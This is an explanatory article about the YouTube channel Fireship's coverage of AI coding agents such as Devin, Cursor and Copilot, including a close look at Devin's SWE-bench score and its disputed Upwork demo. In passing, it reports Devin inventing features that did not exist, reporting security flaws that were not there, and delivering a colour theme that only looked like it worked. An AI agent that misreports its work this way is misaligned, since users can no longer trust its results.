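# Fireship's coverage of AI coding agents, from Devin to Cursor

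## Fireship and its news videos about AI

Fireship is a YouTube channel for programmers that Jeff Delaney, a self-taught web developer, founded in 2017. It became known for very fast tutorials, especially the series "100 Seconds of Code", and since 2022 it has also covered technology news in short, joke-filled videos called The Code Report. Electrify Video Partners, a London company with a stake in the channel, gives it 4.3 million subscribers and 760 million lifetime views in a list of channels. The figures date from 2026, since the list includes deals from that year.

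Much of the channel's news since 2023 has been about AI, including AI that writes code. It has covered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types; Cursor, a code editor with AI built in; and Devin, which Cognition announced in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Most Fireship viewers write software or are learning to, and a running joke on the channel is that AI has already taken their jobs.

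### From Angular tutorials to The Code Report

The channel was first called Angular Firebase, after two Google products for building web applications. Angular is a framework for the part of an application that runs in the browser, and Firebase supplies the database and other services behind it. YesPress' *jeff delaney*, an unsigned profile, dates the launch to 7 April 2017 and the name change to 2019. Delaney wanted to be a pilot, then turned to accounting before taking up web development, according to the blurb for a filmed interview in Wizdeo's *Meet Jeff Delaney* (2023).

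Tutorials on a single product have a limited audience because users of rival products have no reason to watch. Delaney widened his subject from Angular with Firebase to Firebase in general, and then to programming as a whole. According to Engineer's Codex's *How Fireship became YouTube's favorite programmer*, he quickened the pace and added more jokes as he did so. His 100-second videos covered topics that would normally need half an hour. A video list from LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media, dates the one on Big-O notation, a way of describing how an algorithm's running time grows, to December 2019 and the one on the programming language Rust to October 2021, and shows the format still in use in January 2026. One "100 Seconds" video on web interfaces lasts more than eleven minutes because a full build-along follows the short explanation.

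The Code Report began on 1 February 2022 with a video about a student who used Python to track Elon Musk's private jet. According to Engineer's Codex, a software engineering newsletter, adding news to tutorials makes commercial sense because a news video gets most of its views at once, while an explainer on the C language keeps getting them for years. After ChatGPT arrived, the channel had far more news to report. In March 2023, the month of GPT-4 and ChatGPT's plugins, it had 16.9 million views and gained 120,000 subscribers, both records at the time. It broke both records in December 2023, with over 20 million views and 150,000 new subscribers.

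The newsletter credits the AI boom for this growth. That is plausible, but monthly totals do not separate the AI videos from everything else the channel published, and some of the newsletter's numbers are unreliable. It gives Fireship 200 million total views at a little over 3 million subscribers, whereas WizTracker, a channel statistics site, lists 483 million at 3.33 million. Either way, Fireship was already growing fast while publishing a lot of AI news a year before Devin appeared.

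### How a news video is built

Delaney does not show his face, so a Fireship video is a dry voice over a rapid series of memes, film clips, screenshots and code. Most of the news videos last three to five minutes. The listing beside Fireship's *Grok 4 pushes humanity closer to AGI… but there’s a problem* shows a length of 3:23 for a video on Apple's 2025 developer conference and 3:56 for one on a Google Cloud outage. Transcript.lol's *Fireship Transcript on Youtube* lists "The Gemini Lie", about Google's AI model, at 4:05.

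The video of 21 January 2025 follows the usual format. It covers DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and that anyone may download and use commercially. The title is "This free Chinese AI just crushed OpenAI's $200 o1 model...". In the script, which the English-learning site VoiceTube (2025) has published in full, the narrator makes the milder claim that R1 is "on par" with o1 and ahead of it on some tests. Shortly afterwards, the narrator tells viewers never to trust such tests and mentions that OpenAI had funded the makers of a popular mathematics benchmark.

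Fireship routinely uses overstated titles, and not only for videos about AI. In November 2024 it published "CSS just changed forever", whose description begins by announcing a new logo for CSS, the language that sets the look of web pages. In October 2025 it titled a roundup of announcements at a developer conference "OpenAI just made your entire tech stack obsolete". Regular viewers have had plenty of practice discounting such titles, but someone who sees one for the first time in a list of recommendations may take it literally.

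The R1 video begins with a flat one-sentence summary of the event, in which the narrator complains that he is "stupidly paying $200 a month" for the OpenAI model that R1 rivals. He then divides the technology world into pessimists, who think AI is overhyped, and optimists, who expect a superintelligence. He says nobody knows who is right, but "pessimists sound smart, while optimists make money". Only after this does he give the programme's identifying line, "It is January 21st, 2025, and you're watching The Code Report".

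Alongside its jokes, the video gives a substantial technical explanation. The narrator downloads a small version of R1 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), which takes up 4.7 gigabytes, and notes that the full version has 671 billion and needs over 400 gigabytes and powerful hardware. He contrasts supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model worked solutions, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem several times, a rule scores each attempt, and training shifts the model towards the kind of attempt that scored higher. His practical advice includes keeping requests to a reasoning model short and saving it for hard problems in mathematics or code.

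This is a sound sketch of reinforcement learning, though it leaves out some simple arithmetic. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for all the model's attempts at the same problem, and counts the attempt as good only if it beats that average. The narrator also wrongly says that R1 involved no supervised fine-tuning. That is true of R1-Zero, an experimental sister model, but DeepSeek did use worked examples in training R1 itself, according to the paper he mentions. The error is acceptable in a four-minute video that gets the general idea right, but it is a reason not to treat the videos as reference works.

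The narrator uses the lesson to introduce the sponsor, saying that anyone who wants to build the future with AI must learn it from the ground up. The sponsor, Brilliant, is an online course company that teaches AI. Four more sentences of advertising follow, including a free trial through a Fireship link, and then the standard sign-off.

Six days later the channel returned to DeepSeek, after the model's success had wiped close to a trillion dollars off the stock market. GoTranscript's *DeepSeek R1 Disrupts Big Tech and Shocks Wall Street (Full Transcript)* (2025) has the same date line and sign-off but no sponsor's message, and it briefly explains why investors had valued the chipmaker Nvidia so highly. The narrator, who on 21 January had described the optimists as the ones making money, now calls AI a "grift" that depends on the technology staying expensive. He closes by announcing that the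 AI hype is over and that he looks forward to brain chips and artificial meat printers. Fireship still went on covering AI, and the 2025 titles on thereflex.nl show that videos on OpenAI's o3-mini and Musk's Grok 3 soon followed.

The two scripts make it hard to extract a forecast about AI from any one video, because the narrator adopts whichever attitude suits the week's news and exaggerates it. He sometimes says he is joking, as he does after a line about filming the moon landing in Nevada, but he mostly leaves the audience to work that out.

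### Income and the Electrify deal

Fireship earns money from YouTube advertising, sponsors and paid courses. Brilliant is the most frequent sponsor in LunarCrush's list of videos, and other sponsors include makers of AI coding tools. Some videos have no sponsor, and the description of a 2023 video about new databases stresses that no company paid to be included. Video descriptions have also advertised Fireship PRO, a paid membership tied to the channel's courses, for years. Fireship's GitHub page has material for courses on building websites and taking payments online. Delaney has also accepted donations, promising in *Become a sponsor to Jeff Delaney* to pass every dollar on to other developers. The amount earned from each source is not public.

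In 2024 Electrify bought a stake in Fireship. Electrify, founded in 2021, invests in established YouTube channels and takes over much of the work of running them. Its best-known channel is the science series Veritasium. It raised $85 million from the private equity fund Capital D in September 2023, according to Kidscreen's *Inside Electrify’s mission to spark kids YouTube channel growth* (2024). Electrify has not published the price of the Fireship deal or the size of its stake, but its standard offer is to buy at least half of a business, according to Electrify Video Partners' *We scale creator businesses*.

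Electrify gives only a general assurance about editorial control, telling prospective sellers that they will keep creative control and "remain the creative lead". The same page lists "content strategy" among the things Electrify does after investing, and its sales staff handle sponsorships from the first briefing through approvals to delivery. Electrify writes that it has been developing new content for Fireship, strengthening the team and expanding the brand. No statement by Delaney on the subject has surfaced. None of this suggests that Electrify dictates what the narrator says about any product, but an assurance in a sales pitch is weak evidence of how the channel works in practice. Because the team has grown, a given script from 2025 or later may not be Delaney's work alone.

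The available evidence suggests that Electrify Video Partners invested in Fireship after the channel's video on Devin, which matters to any claim that investors shaped the video's tone. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, announced Devin on 12 March, and the video came out that month. On 16 April, Hale (2024), in *Animated YouTube channel Simple History gets 7-figure investment from Electrify Video Partners*, called Simple History the sixth channel in Electrify's portfolio and named the other five, which did not include Fireship. Kidscreen still counted six on 24 May and reported that Electrify planned to unveil two more investments in the second half of the year. Electrify's own list shows only two further investments dated 2024, in Fireship and the aviation channel Mentour Pilot, whose deal The Drop reported on 1 August in *Digital creator investor Electrify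 forges alliance with aviation channel Mentour Pilot* (2024).

So the investment probably came after the Devin video, and most likely after May. The exact date is unknown, and a deal can exist for some time before the public hears of it. According to Tubefilter, Veritasium's founder signed with Electrify in April 2023, but many viewers learned of it only much later, when the channel visibly changed. Fireship could have had an unannounced agreement in early March 2024, though the two counts of six channels make that less likely.

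### Coding assistants and coding agents

The AI tools in Fireship's videos differ in how much work they leave to the programmer. With a coding assistant, such as early versions of GitHub Copilot, the programmer directs every step. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders. The programmer finds and opens the faulty code, then starts typing a correction or a request for one. The assistant suggests some lines of code, and the programmer reads them and accepts or rejects them. The programmer then runs the shop's tests and decides what to do about any that fail.

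A coding agent receives the complaint about the tax as its task. It searches the files, plans a change, edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to try again, repeating the cycle until the tests pass or it stops. The programmer may see nothing until a finished change arrives for review. An agent therefore needs tools as well as a model that can write code. Cognition gave Devin a shell (a window for typed commands), a code editor and a web browser, all inside an environment isolated from other systems.

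Agents can handle long tasks because they can run code and react to the result. If a job took twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and no mistake could be repaired, it would succeed only about 36% of the time. An agent that notices a failed test can go back and fix the step that caused it. But an agent can also go wrong for a long time without anyone noticing, which is much less likely with an assistant.

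Talk Python Training's *agentic ai programming for python* puts agents in an entirely different category from Copilot-style autocomplete, but the boundary is less sharp in use. Devin sends progress updates and lets a person review its work at certain points, as Real Python's *Devin* notes. Many products now work both as assistants and as agents. The distinction still matters in discussions of jobs, because an assistant makes programmers faster, which may or may not reduce how many a company wants, whereas the makers of an agent offer to take over whole tasks that an employee would otherwise do.

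### Transcripts, titles and descriptions

Full transcripts are available for the DeepSeek videos of 21 and 27 January 2025, neither of which is about coding agents. Both transcripts contain mishearings, so a quotation may have a word wrong. GoTranscript has "CloudSonic" where the narrator evidently said Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and VoiceTube has "Epic AI" for the research group Epoch AI.

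No transcript of the Devin video has surfaced. clip.africa's video list *introducing devin* gives its title, "AI just officially took our jobs… I hate you Devin", and a running time of 4:14, but does not name the channel. For the video on vibe coding (making software by telling an AI what is wanted and barely reading the code) and most of the others on coding tools, the evidence consists of titles, short descriptions and viewers' discussion. These show how Fireship presented a video and how some viewers took it, but not whether the narrator defended the claim in the title or, as with R1, weakened it within a minute.

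## Devin: the launch, Fireship's video and the disputed demo

Cognition had about ten employees and had worked in secret until it announced Devin on 12 March 2024. Alongside the announcement, it published short films in which Devin builds and publishes a website, fixes a bug in an open-source algebra program, and sets up the training of an AI model given only a link to a research project. One film of Devin fixing a bug had more than 30 million views on X by January 2026, according to *Cognition*, Yuan and Chen's profile of the company for investors.

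Orosz quotes the launch message in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers. Cognition wrote that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies, completed real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, and resolved 13.86% of the issues in SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports. Cognition did not name the interviewing companies in the message, so outsiders could not check that claim. The evidence for the Upwork jobs was one of the films. Only the SWE-bench figure came from a public test with fixed rules.

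At first, Cognition let only a few people selected from a waiting list try Devin. One of them was Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he found that Devin could plan, research, write and debug code by itself but was slow and often broke.

### What the 13.86% measured

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 12 popular Python projects. The researchers kept those that maintainers had accepted ("merged"), that resolved a reported issue and that came with new tests. At least one test had to fail before the change and pass after it. That left 2,294 tasks.

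For each task, the AI receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the human fix, but not the new tests. It has to produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. A program then applies the patch and runs the tests, including a median of 51 that check whether the rest of the software still works. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

The average SWE-bench project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the average human fix changes 33 lines, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work. A partial fix gets no credit. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after the launch, describes a task in which Devin had to add an option to all the dataset functions in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Devin failed the task because it changed several of the functions correctly but missed two.

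To save time, Cognition ran Devin on a random 570 of the 2,294 tasks. Devin had up to 45 minutes for each and no human help. Cognition restored the test files after every run in case Devin had altered them. Devin resolved 79 of the 570 issues, or 13.86%. Given the sample size, Devin would probably have scored between 11% and 17% on the full test.

Cognition compared this with two figures for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues, about 45, when a keyword search chose which files it would read. In one setting, for almost half of the tasks, the search found none of the files that the human fix had changed. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly those files, it resolved 4.80% of the issues, or 110.

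In both cases Claude 2 had to write its patch using only the text it was given, without opening another file, running the program or seeing a test fail. Devin could do all of these repeatedly, and 72% of its successful runs lasted more than ten minutes. Wu had added a note to the launch post saying that all the other models were told which files to edit, but that applies only to the 4.80% figure. In the technical report Cognition explained both conditions and conceded that neither was "strictly comparable" with an agent's conditions.

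The 13.86% was still a real advance, though probably more in method than in the underlying model. According to Yuan and Chen, early versions of Devin relied on models such as GPT-4 Turbo. Jimenez and colleagues measured GPT-4 Turbo alone at 1.31% with the keyword search. If Devin used a model of about that quality, most of its lead came from exploring the project, running code and trying again. The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming* pointed out that the comparison left out GPT-4 Turbo and the newer Claude 3. Including them would not have changed the ranking, since the largest Claude 3 model reached only 3.79% under the same conditions.

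Some of Devin's failures came from flaws in the tests. One task required an exact error message that nobody could have guessed from the issue. When Cognition showed Devin the final tests in advance, its success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100 tasks. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later released SWE-bench Verified, an improved version meant to address vague issues and over-specific tests.

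Few people who saw the launch probably knew any of this. Orosz explained the number more simply, saying that Devin had solved about one issue in seven. He had no human scores for comparison, but guessed that a junior engineer would do at least as well and a senior engineer would solve nearly all of the issues. He also thought start-ups had a commercial reason to promise to replace engineers, because GitHub Copilot already dominated the market for tools that helped them.

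### Fireship's video

Fireship covered the launch that same month under the title "AI just officially took our jobs… I hate you Devin". Taken literally, the claim about jobs was false, because Devin had failed six out of every seven SWE-bench tasks and companies could not simply sign up to use it. The second half of the title is a joking complaint about a new colleague, which works because Cognition had already presented the software as a member of staff. Devin has a human first name, and Wu called it a "tireless, skilled teammate" and ended the launch post with a section headed "Hire Devin". The launch did alarm many programmers.

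Without a transcript, we cannot tell whether the narrator accepted the Upwork claim, made fun of it or mentioned the low success rate. The video was made in March, so it could not have drawn on the detailed case against the Upwork film, which appeared in April. When the video came out, little information was available beyond Cognition's own material and the impressions of a few early users.

### The Upwork job

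Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, made the case against the film in a video titled "Debunking Devin: 'First AI Software Engineer' Upwork lie exposed". Brown has worked as a developer for more than 37 years, at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and various start-ups, according to freeCodeCamp's *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*.

The client in the film had found a public repository of AI models for detecting road damage but could not get the right versions of the software to work together. The client asked for an estimate and "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", a computer rented from Amazon. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports that Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the post, about wanting to run the models, and told it to "figure it out". Cognition's mistake was to leave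 out the next sentence, which contained the request for instructions, so Devin never saw what the client wanted.

Devin set up the software, wrote and debugged code, ran a model and compiled a report on the results, but it did not write the instructions. Gun.io's *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024) reproduces Brown's list of what the instructions should have covered: which type of cloud computer and operating system to choose, how to install the models and the programs they depend on, how to deal with four-year-old software, and how to move data on and off the machine. Brown said a human developer would have begun by asking the client questions. He thought that working out what a customer needs was the hardest part of the job, and that AI could not do it.

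Brown's most damaging finding was that Devin had been fixing its own mistake. The film shows Devin correcting an error in a file, which looks like a repair to the client's code. Brown searched the repository and could not find the file, because Devin had written it during the job. He also found that the repository already had instructions, which still worked after a small change, so the job needed almost no new code. He got the same results in about half an hour by setting up a cloud computer and running two commands, while the timestamps in Devin's chat stretched over many hours and into the next day.

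Programmers routinely fix their own mistakes, and an agent has to be able to do so too. Cognition gives an example from SWE-bench in which Devin adds a faulty line, sees the tests fail and corrects it. Brown objected that the film let viewers think Devin had found faults in someone else's code. He also objected to the description under the film, which promised that viewers would see Devin get paid for its work. This claim is the "lie" in his title. The film shows no client accepting the work and no payment, so on that evidence he was right that Cognition had not backed up the claim. The client, who has a YouTube channel called Computer Vision Engineer, later made a video about what Devin had got wrong.

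Brown critiqued only one film. He did not test Devin on other work or address its SWE-bench result. Cognition had put Devin's code edits for that test online for anyone to run. The timestamps are weaker evidence than the missing file, because Devin may have been waiting for a reply during a long gap in the chat. The search box shows the words "road damage", so the job was also hand-picked, but companies commonly choose favourable examples for advertising. Brown said that "Devin can do some impressive things" and that he wished the company had been truthful about them.

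Cognition did not reply on its blog, which has no posts between the technical report of 15 March and a product update on 5 June, but it may have responded elsewhere. On 18 April Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, ran an item headed "Devin reversing ambitious claims". According to its summary, Cognition had toned down expectations and an open-source tool had outperformed Devin.

### The paid release and Answer.AI's trial

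Cognition opened Devin to the public in December 2024 at $500 a month and continued to call it an "AI software engineer". In *The Pulse #118*, Orosz (2024) thought that for engineers who write code themselves, Devin looked less useful than an AI code editor. He wrote that in large codebases it might take on work that companies would otherwise give to interns or junior engineers. It is unclear whether Fireship covered the paid release or returned to the Upwork dispute.

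Independent users could now try Devin on tasks they chose themselves. In January 2025, Husain, Flath and Whitaker of Answer.AI, an AI research company, reported on a month of doing so in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Of the 20 tasks they counted, 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive.

The trial started well. Devin copied data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the technical documentation and guided its user through the permissions. The task took about an hour but needed only a few minutes of the user's attention. Whitaker had Devin build a tracker for the positions of Jupiter and Saturn, and managed the whole job from a phone.

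Devin did badly on later tasks that seemed no harder. The team asked it to put several applications on a single deployment at Railway, a hosting company, which Railway does not allow. Devin spent more than a day on it and invented features that did not exist. In a security review of fewer than 700 lines of code, it reported flaws that were not there. A colour theme it produced for a website appeared to work until the team noticed that the colours were the defaults. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes.

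Three successes in 20 is 15%, close to Devin's SWE-bench score, but the tasks were too different for the match to mean much. The sample was also so small that, if the tasks were a random selection of the team's work, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The team also couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, which is more informative than the success rate. A tool that reliably handles one job in seven is useful if someone knows which job to give it. Otherwise, someone has to check every result, which can take longer than doing the work. Husain and colleagues went back to tools such as Cursor, which let a developer correct the AI after each small step.

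### Devin by late 2026

Devin has changed a great deal since these results. Devin 2.0, released in April 2025, drafts a plan that the user can edit or approve before the work begins. In the Upwork job, this step would have given someone a chance to notice that the plan contained no instructions for the client. In July 2025 Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf, an AI code editor, which gave it a product for programmers who want to work more directly with the code. Cognition also offers a version in which one Devin divides a large job among up to ten others.

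According to Yuan and Chen, Cognition reported in November 2025 that customers were merging about 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from about 34%. A merge is in one way better evidence than a passed test, because someone responsible for the software has decided to keep the change. But the rate also depends on what customers ask for. Those who have learned to give Devin small, well-defined jobs will merge more of its work even if Devin has not improved.

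SWE-bench scores rose much faster. Yuan and Chen give 70.3% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic launched in February 2025, and later models have scored well above that. The figure is not directly comparable with Devin's 13.86% because the Verified version has fewer faulty tasks, but that cannot account for most of the fivefold difference.

Cognition has grown at a similar pace. Its annualised revenue rose from $492 million in May 2026 to almost $900 million in September, according to Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026). By 3 December it was over $1.4 billion, and the company had raised more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. Cognition (2026) lists Nvidia, Goldman Sachs, NASA and the US Navy among its customers and says 14,000 engineers at the bank Citi have access to Devin. About a fifth of Devin sessions now involve security work. Cognition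 is also spending its cash quickly, according to The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn*.

In November, Shao (2026) reported in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* that the newest product, Devin Bots, can oversee a software project for days or weeks. Cognition's examples include a bot that keeps a company's Android app consistent with its iPhone version and another that fixes each reported bug. In March 2024, Devin had 45 minutes to fix a single reported issue and usually failed.

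## GitHub Copilot, Cursor and vibe coding on the channel

When Fireship covered Devin in March 2024, hardly any viewers could use it. Viewers could install GitHub Copilot or Cursor right after watching a video, so the channel's coverage of such tools includes practical instruction as well as news.

### GitHub Copilot

The earliest trace of a Fireship video about Copilot is in the description of "Masterclass: AI-driven Development for Programmers", a tutorial on building a web application with AI prompts, published on 5 April 2023. The description, which LunarCrush reproduces, has a link labelled "Copilot X", apparently to an earlier video on the channel. GitHub had announced Copilot X, a version of Copilot with a chat window, about two weeks before the tutorial. Copilot itself went on sale in 2022, so an older video may exist. Fireship also made a video about Copilot's free tier, which offered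 2,000 code suggestions and 50 chat messages a month. Rowe called that video solid but short on nuance in *Fireship's GitHub Copilot Free Take*.

Fireship (2025) announced in *Microsoft just opened the flood gates…* on 20 May 2025 that Microsoft had made Copilot "free and open source software under the MIT License". This licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. According to the video's description, viewers could "as of today" use it to build their own billion-dollar competitor.

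Microsoft had announced something narrower. Two members of the team behind VS Code, its code editor, discussed the plan on the web development podcast Syntax. According to the notes for the episode, *Fork Yeah! Microsoft Open Sourcing Copilot*, Microsoft would open the AI features that Copilot adds to VS Code. It would still charge for the computers that run the models, for the more advanced models and for services to large companies. A rival could reuse the features but would still need a model and someone to pay for running it. The team also described the release as still to come, so "as of today" was premature.

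The video may have been more careful than its description. Chaindesk, a company that sells AI chatbots, has published machine-written summaries of several Fireship videos. The summaries garble names, turning Amazon's Kiro into both "Kira" and "Curo", so they are more reliable for a video's subjects than for its wording. According to Chaindesk's *Microsoft just opened the flood gates…*, the video said the decision was an attempt to keep web developers using Microsoft's products and mentioned that Cursor was worth $9 billion. Cursor's makers had built it from VS Code's open-source code, so the joke about a billion-dollar competitor had some basis.

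### The vibe coding video

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 to describe a way of working with Cursor. In a post quoted in *Vibe Coding* (2025), he described accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back to the AI without comment. The code grew "beyond my usual comprehension", and when the AI could not fix a bug, he sometimes worked around it.

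Fireship's video "The 'vibe coding' mind virus explained…" followed on 26 March. The title likens the practice to a disease, but in the description Fireship promises to teach viewers "how to vibe code properly" and lists tips for beginners among the topics.

Chaindesk's summary of the same title and Merge Society's *Vibe Coding* (2025) both give an idea of the video's contents. *Vibe Coding* is an unsigned article that gives the video's date and covers the same examples and advice, so it is probably a reworking of the video. But it also has long passages that are missing from Chaindesk's outline, and its jokes may not be Fireship's.

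The successful example was a multiplayer flight simulator by Pieter Levels, who makes and sells small online products alone and had never made a game before. According to VibeCodeHQ's *One Year of Vibe Coding* (2026), he built it with Cursor in three hours on 22 February 2025, and within 17 days it was earning $87,000 a month. Merge Society attributes the income to advertising space inside the game. Levels already had a large online following and years of experience in launching websites, so a beginner could not expect the same result.

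As an example of failure, Fireship linked to a Reddit discussion about a developer whose vibe-coded subscription service was attacked after it gained paying customers. Merge Society quotes the developer's complaint that strangers were using up the service's API keys, bypassing the subscription and creating junk entries in the database. An API key works like a password for a paid service, and the owner is billed for its use. If the AI puts the key in code that every visitor's browser downloads, anyone can copy it. A subscription check that runs only in the browser is also easy to bypass. A developer who doesn't read the code may discover either mistake only after someone exploits it.

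The advice began with choosing popular tools, such as React for the visible part of a website. A model's training data contains far more examples of these than of obscure ones, so it makes fewer mistakes with them. The advice then recommended version control, and the description links to Fireship's own course on Git, the standard program for it. Git saves snapshots of the project on command. A programmer who saves one before each request can see which lines the AI changed, and can go back if adding a button breaks the login page.

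Viewers should also divide a large request into small steps, as a product manager does for a team, and give the AI the context for each one. For a new page, that context might be a screenshot of the intended design and the documentation for the tools involved. A request to add a date picker to one form, with a picture of it, leaves the AI only a few decisions, compared with hundreds for "Build me a booking site," and the result is much easier to check.

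This is sensible advice, and most of it reverses what Karpathy described. Small steps and saved versions return control to the programmer, who then uses the AI much like a coding assistant. The advice would have helped the developer in the Reddit discussion less, because saving versions of a program doesn't make it secure. Apart from the failure itself, neither account includes a warning about security among the main rules. Chaindesk's outline ends with the importance of writing skills for programmers, followed directly by an advertisement for Grammarly, which sells a writing assistant.

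Viewers who disliked vibe coding could take the video as support. In *Vibe Coding versus Vibe Debugging*, a discussion on a forum for people learning about AI, one participant complained of losing years to fixing colleagues' hasty code and recommended Fireship's "top notch report", and another agreed. They are only two people, but their reaction fits a video that made fun of vibe coding while teaching a more disciplined version of it.

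### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

In *This unicorn AI startup just collapsed… why?*, released on 3 June 2025, Fireship (2025) covered Builder.ai, a British company that sold apps to customers who could not program. Its investors included Microsoft and SoftBank, and it had once been worth $1.5 billion. According to Chaindesk's summary of the video, Fireship blamed the collapse on fraud and on using underpaid Indian programmers instead of AI. Later reporting supports the fraud claim but contradicts the claim that the company used programmers instead of AI.

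Builder.ai had apparently misled investors about its sales. In provisional accounts, it cut its revenue figures from $220 million to about $55 million for 2024, and from $180 million to about $45 million for 2023. ITPro's *‘The latest example of FOMO investing’* adds that the company owed Amazon's cloud business $88 million, and concludes that the real damage was in "the numbers, not the tech". Chaindesk describes the fraud as invoicing for work that Builder.ai never did. Former staff also said that outside developers billed Builder.ai for hours they had not worked.

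The story that 700 engineers in India had posed as Builder.ai's AI came from a cryptocurrency enthusiast's post on X. Many news outlets repeated it, as did Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, which interviewed former employees and then corrected itself in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*. About 15 engineers, most of them in Britain, had built a real code generator on top of GPT and Claude models. It planned a task, wrote tests, generated code and proposed the change only if the tests passed. Separately, Builder.ai used between 500 and 1,000 outsourced developers in India, Vietnam, Romania and elsewhere to build customers' apps. The company had advertised this human "network of geeks" since 2021.

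The former employees had their own reputations to protect, but their account is more convincing than the viral one. Builder.ai published demonstrations of the generator in April 2024, when commercial models could already write code in minutes. Hiring hundreds of people to imitate such models would have been slower and more expensive. If Chaindesk's summary is right, Fireship was correct that the company depended heavily on human programmers but wrong that they stood in for AI that did not exist. The video came out before the correction, and it is unknown whether Fireship later corrected it.

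### Kiro and "spec-driven development"

Amazon launched Kiro, its AI code editor, on 14 July 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Kiro, an IDE powered by AI agents* (2025). Two days later, Fireship's *AWS just released its Cursor killer…* (2025) described Kiro's method of "spec-driven development". A spec, or specification, sets out in writing what a program should do and how.

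Kiro's makers say it turns a prompt into requirements, a design and a list of tasks before agents write the code. Suppose a shop wants to let customers choose whether to receive marketing emails. The programmer types that request, and Kiro expands it into requirements, for example that the box starts unticked and that the shop records each customer's choice. It then drafts a design covering the form, the database and the connection between them, and uses the design to make a numbered list of tasks. A demonstration in Kiro's *Bring engineering rigor to agentic development* uses a similar feature. The programmer starts the first task, an agent carries it out, and Kiro ticks it off and links to the changes.

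The Decoder reported that Kiro keeps the specification up to date as the code changes. It also has "hooks", which start an agent automatically after an event such as saving a file. One hook might update the tests when part of a web page changes, and another might check for security holes before each Git commit.

Much of this builds the vibe coding video's advice into the editor. Kiro divides the work into small steps and writes down the context each step needs. Cursor relied more on conversation at the time, and VentureBeat summarised it as an editor for "conversational edits and navigation". Cursor users could also write a plan, but they had to choose to. The extra documents make Kiro slower for a small change but more useful on a team, where colleagues can object to a design before an agent builds it.

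Fireship listed "Kiro vs Cursor" among the Kiro video's topics. Chaindesk mentions teamwork and consistent code quality as Kiro's strengths in its summary of the video, but not which editor the narrator preferred. Fireship is more cautious in the description than in the title, asking whether Kiro can "really convince developers to switch" from Cursor, Copilot and similar tools. By October, Fireship was calling Cursor "the IDE of choice for any self-respecting vibe engineer". An IDE is a code editor with other programming tools built in.

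### Later videos on Cursor and Claude Code

Fireship covered Claude Code at its launch in February 2025, calling it an "impressive new CLI tool" (a program run by typing commands). Videos on similar agents from OpenAI and Google followed in April and June. On 14 October, the channel returned to vibe coding with "How to make vibe coding not suck". In the description, Fireship wrote that AI coding "may be overhyped" but that experienced developers could now do it responsibly. Fireship recommended connecting the AI to current documentation and other services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.

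The line about the "self-respecting vibe engineer" comes from the description of a video on Cursor 2.0, published on 30 October. *Fireship's Cursor 2.0 Breakdown*, by Rowe, lists the five features the video covered. Cursor had trained its own fast coding model and redesigned the editor around agents instead of files. Programmers could run several agents at once, each in its own copy of the project so that they did not overwrite each other's changes. Agents could also work in the background on remote computers, and a built-in browser let an agent look at the web page it had made.

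Rowe, who used Cursor daily, agreed that these changes were important but thought the video left out too much. It gave the $20 monthly price without explaining that heavy use of agents quickly uses up the included credit; Rowe considered $30 to $50 more realistic. It also did not discuss the privacy of code sent to Cursor's servers or compare Cursor with Claude Code or Copilot. These omissions would be serious in a buying guide, but a quick tour of new features need not cover all of these points.

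Fireship's warnings from 2025 concerned weaker agents than those now available. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some in the industry still defended reading the code. In March 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, warned that vibe coding builds "shaky foundations" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

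That month, Fireship used Cursor in a video about Cloudflare's copy of Next.js, a popular web framework, to install an agent that helps move a project to the new version, according to Summify. Another 2026 video covered Claude Design, which turns sketches into working page designs, and included a live demonstration, according to BibiGPT's *Claude just got another superpower*. No Fireship video has surfaced on SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which Fortune's *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor* (2026) reported in June, or on Cursor's new name, Grok Build, which DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build…* (2026) reported in December.

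### Sponsorship by makers of coding tools

Several companies that sell AI coding tools have sponsored Fireship videos. The descriptions collected by LunarCrush show at least 13 such videos up to January 2026, though the collection is incomplete.

| Sponsor | Product advertised | Dates of sponsored videos |
|---|---|---|
| DevGPT | Code generation | 8 September 2023 |
| CodeRabbit | AI review of code | 6 March, 30 April, 23 July and 24 September 2025 |
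| Augment | Coding assistant | 8 April 2025 |
| Warp | Command window with coding agents | 6 August 2025 |
| Dreamflow | App building in the browser | 8 August 2025 |
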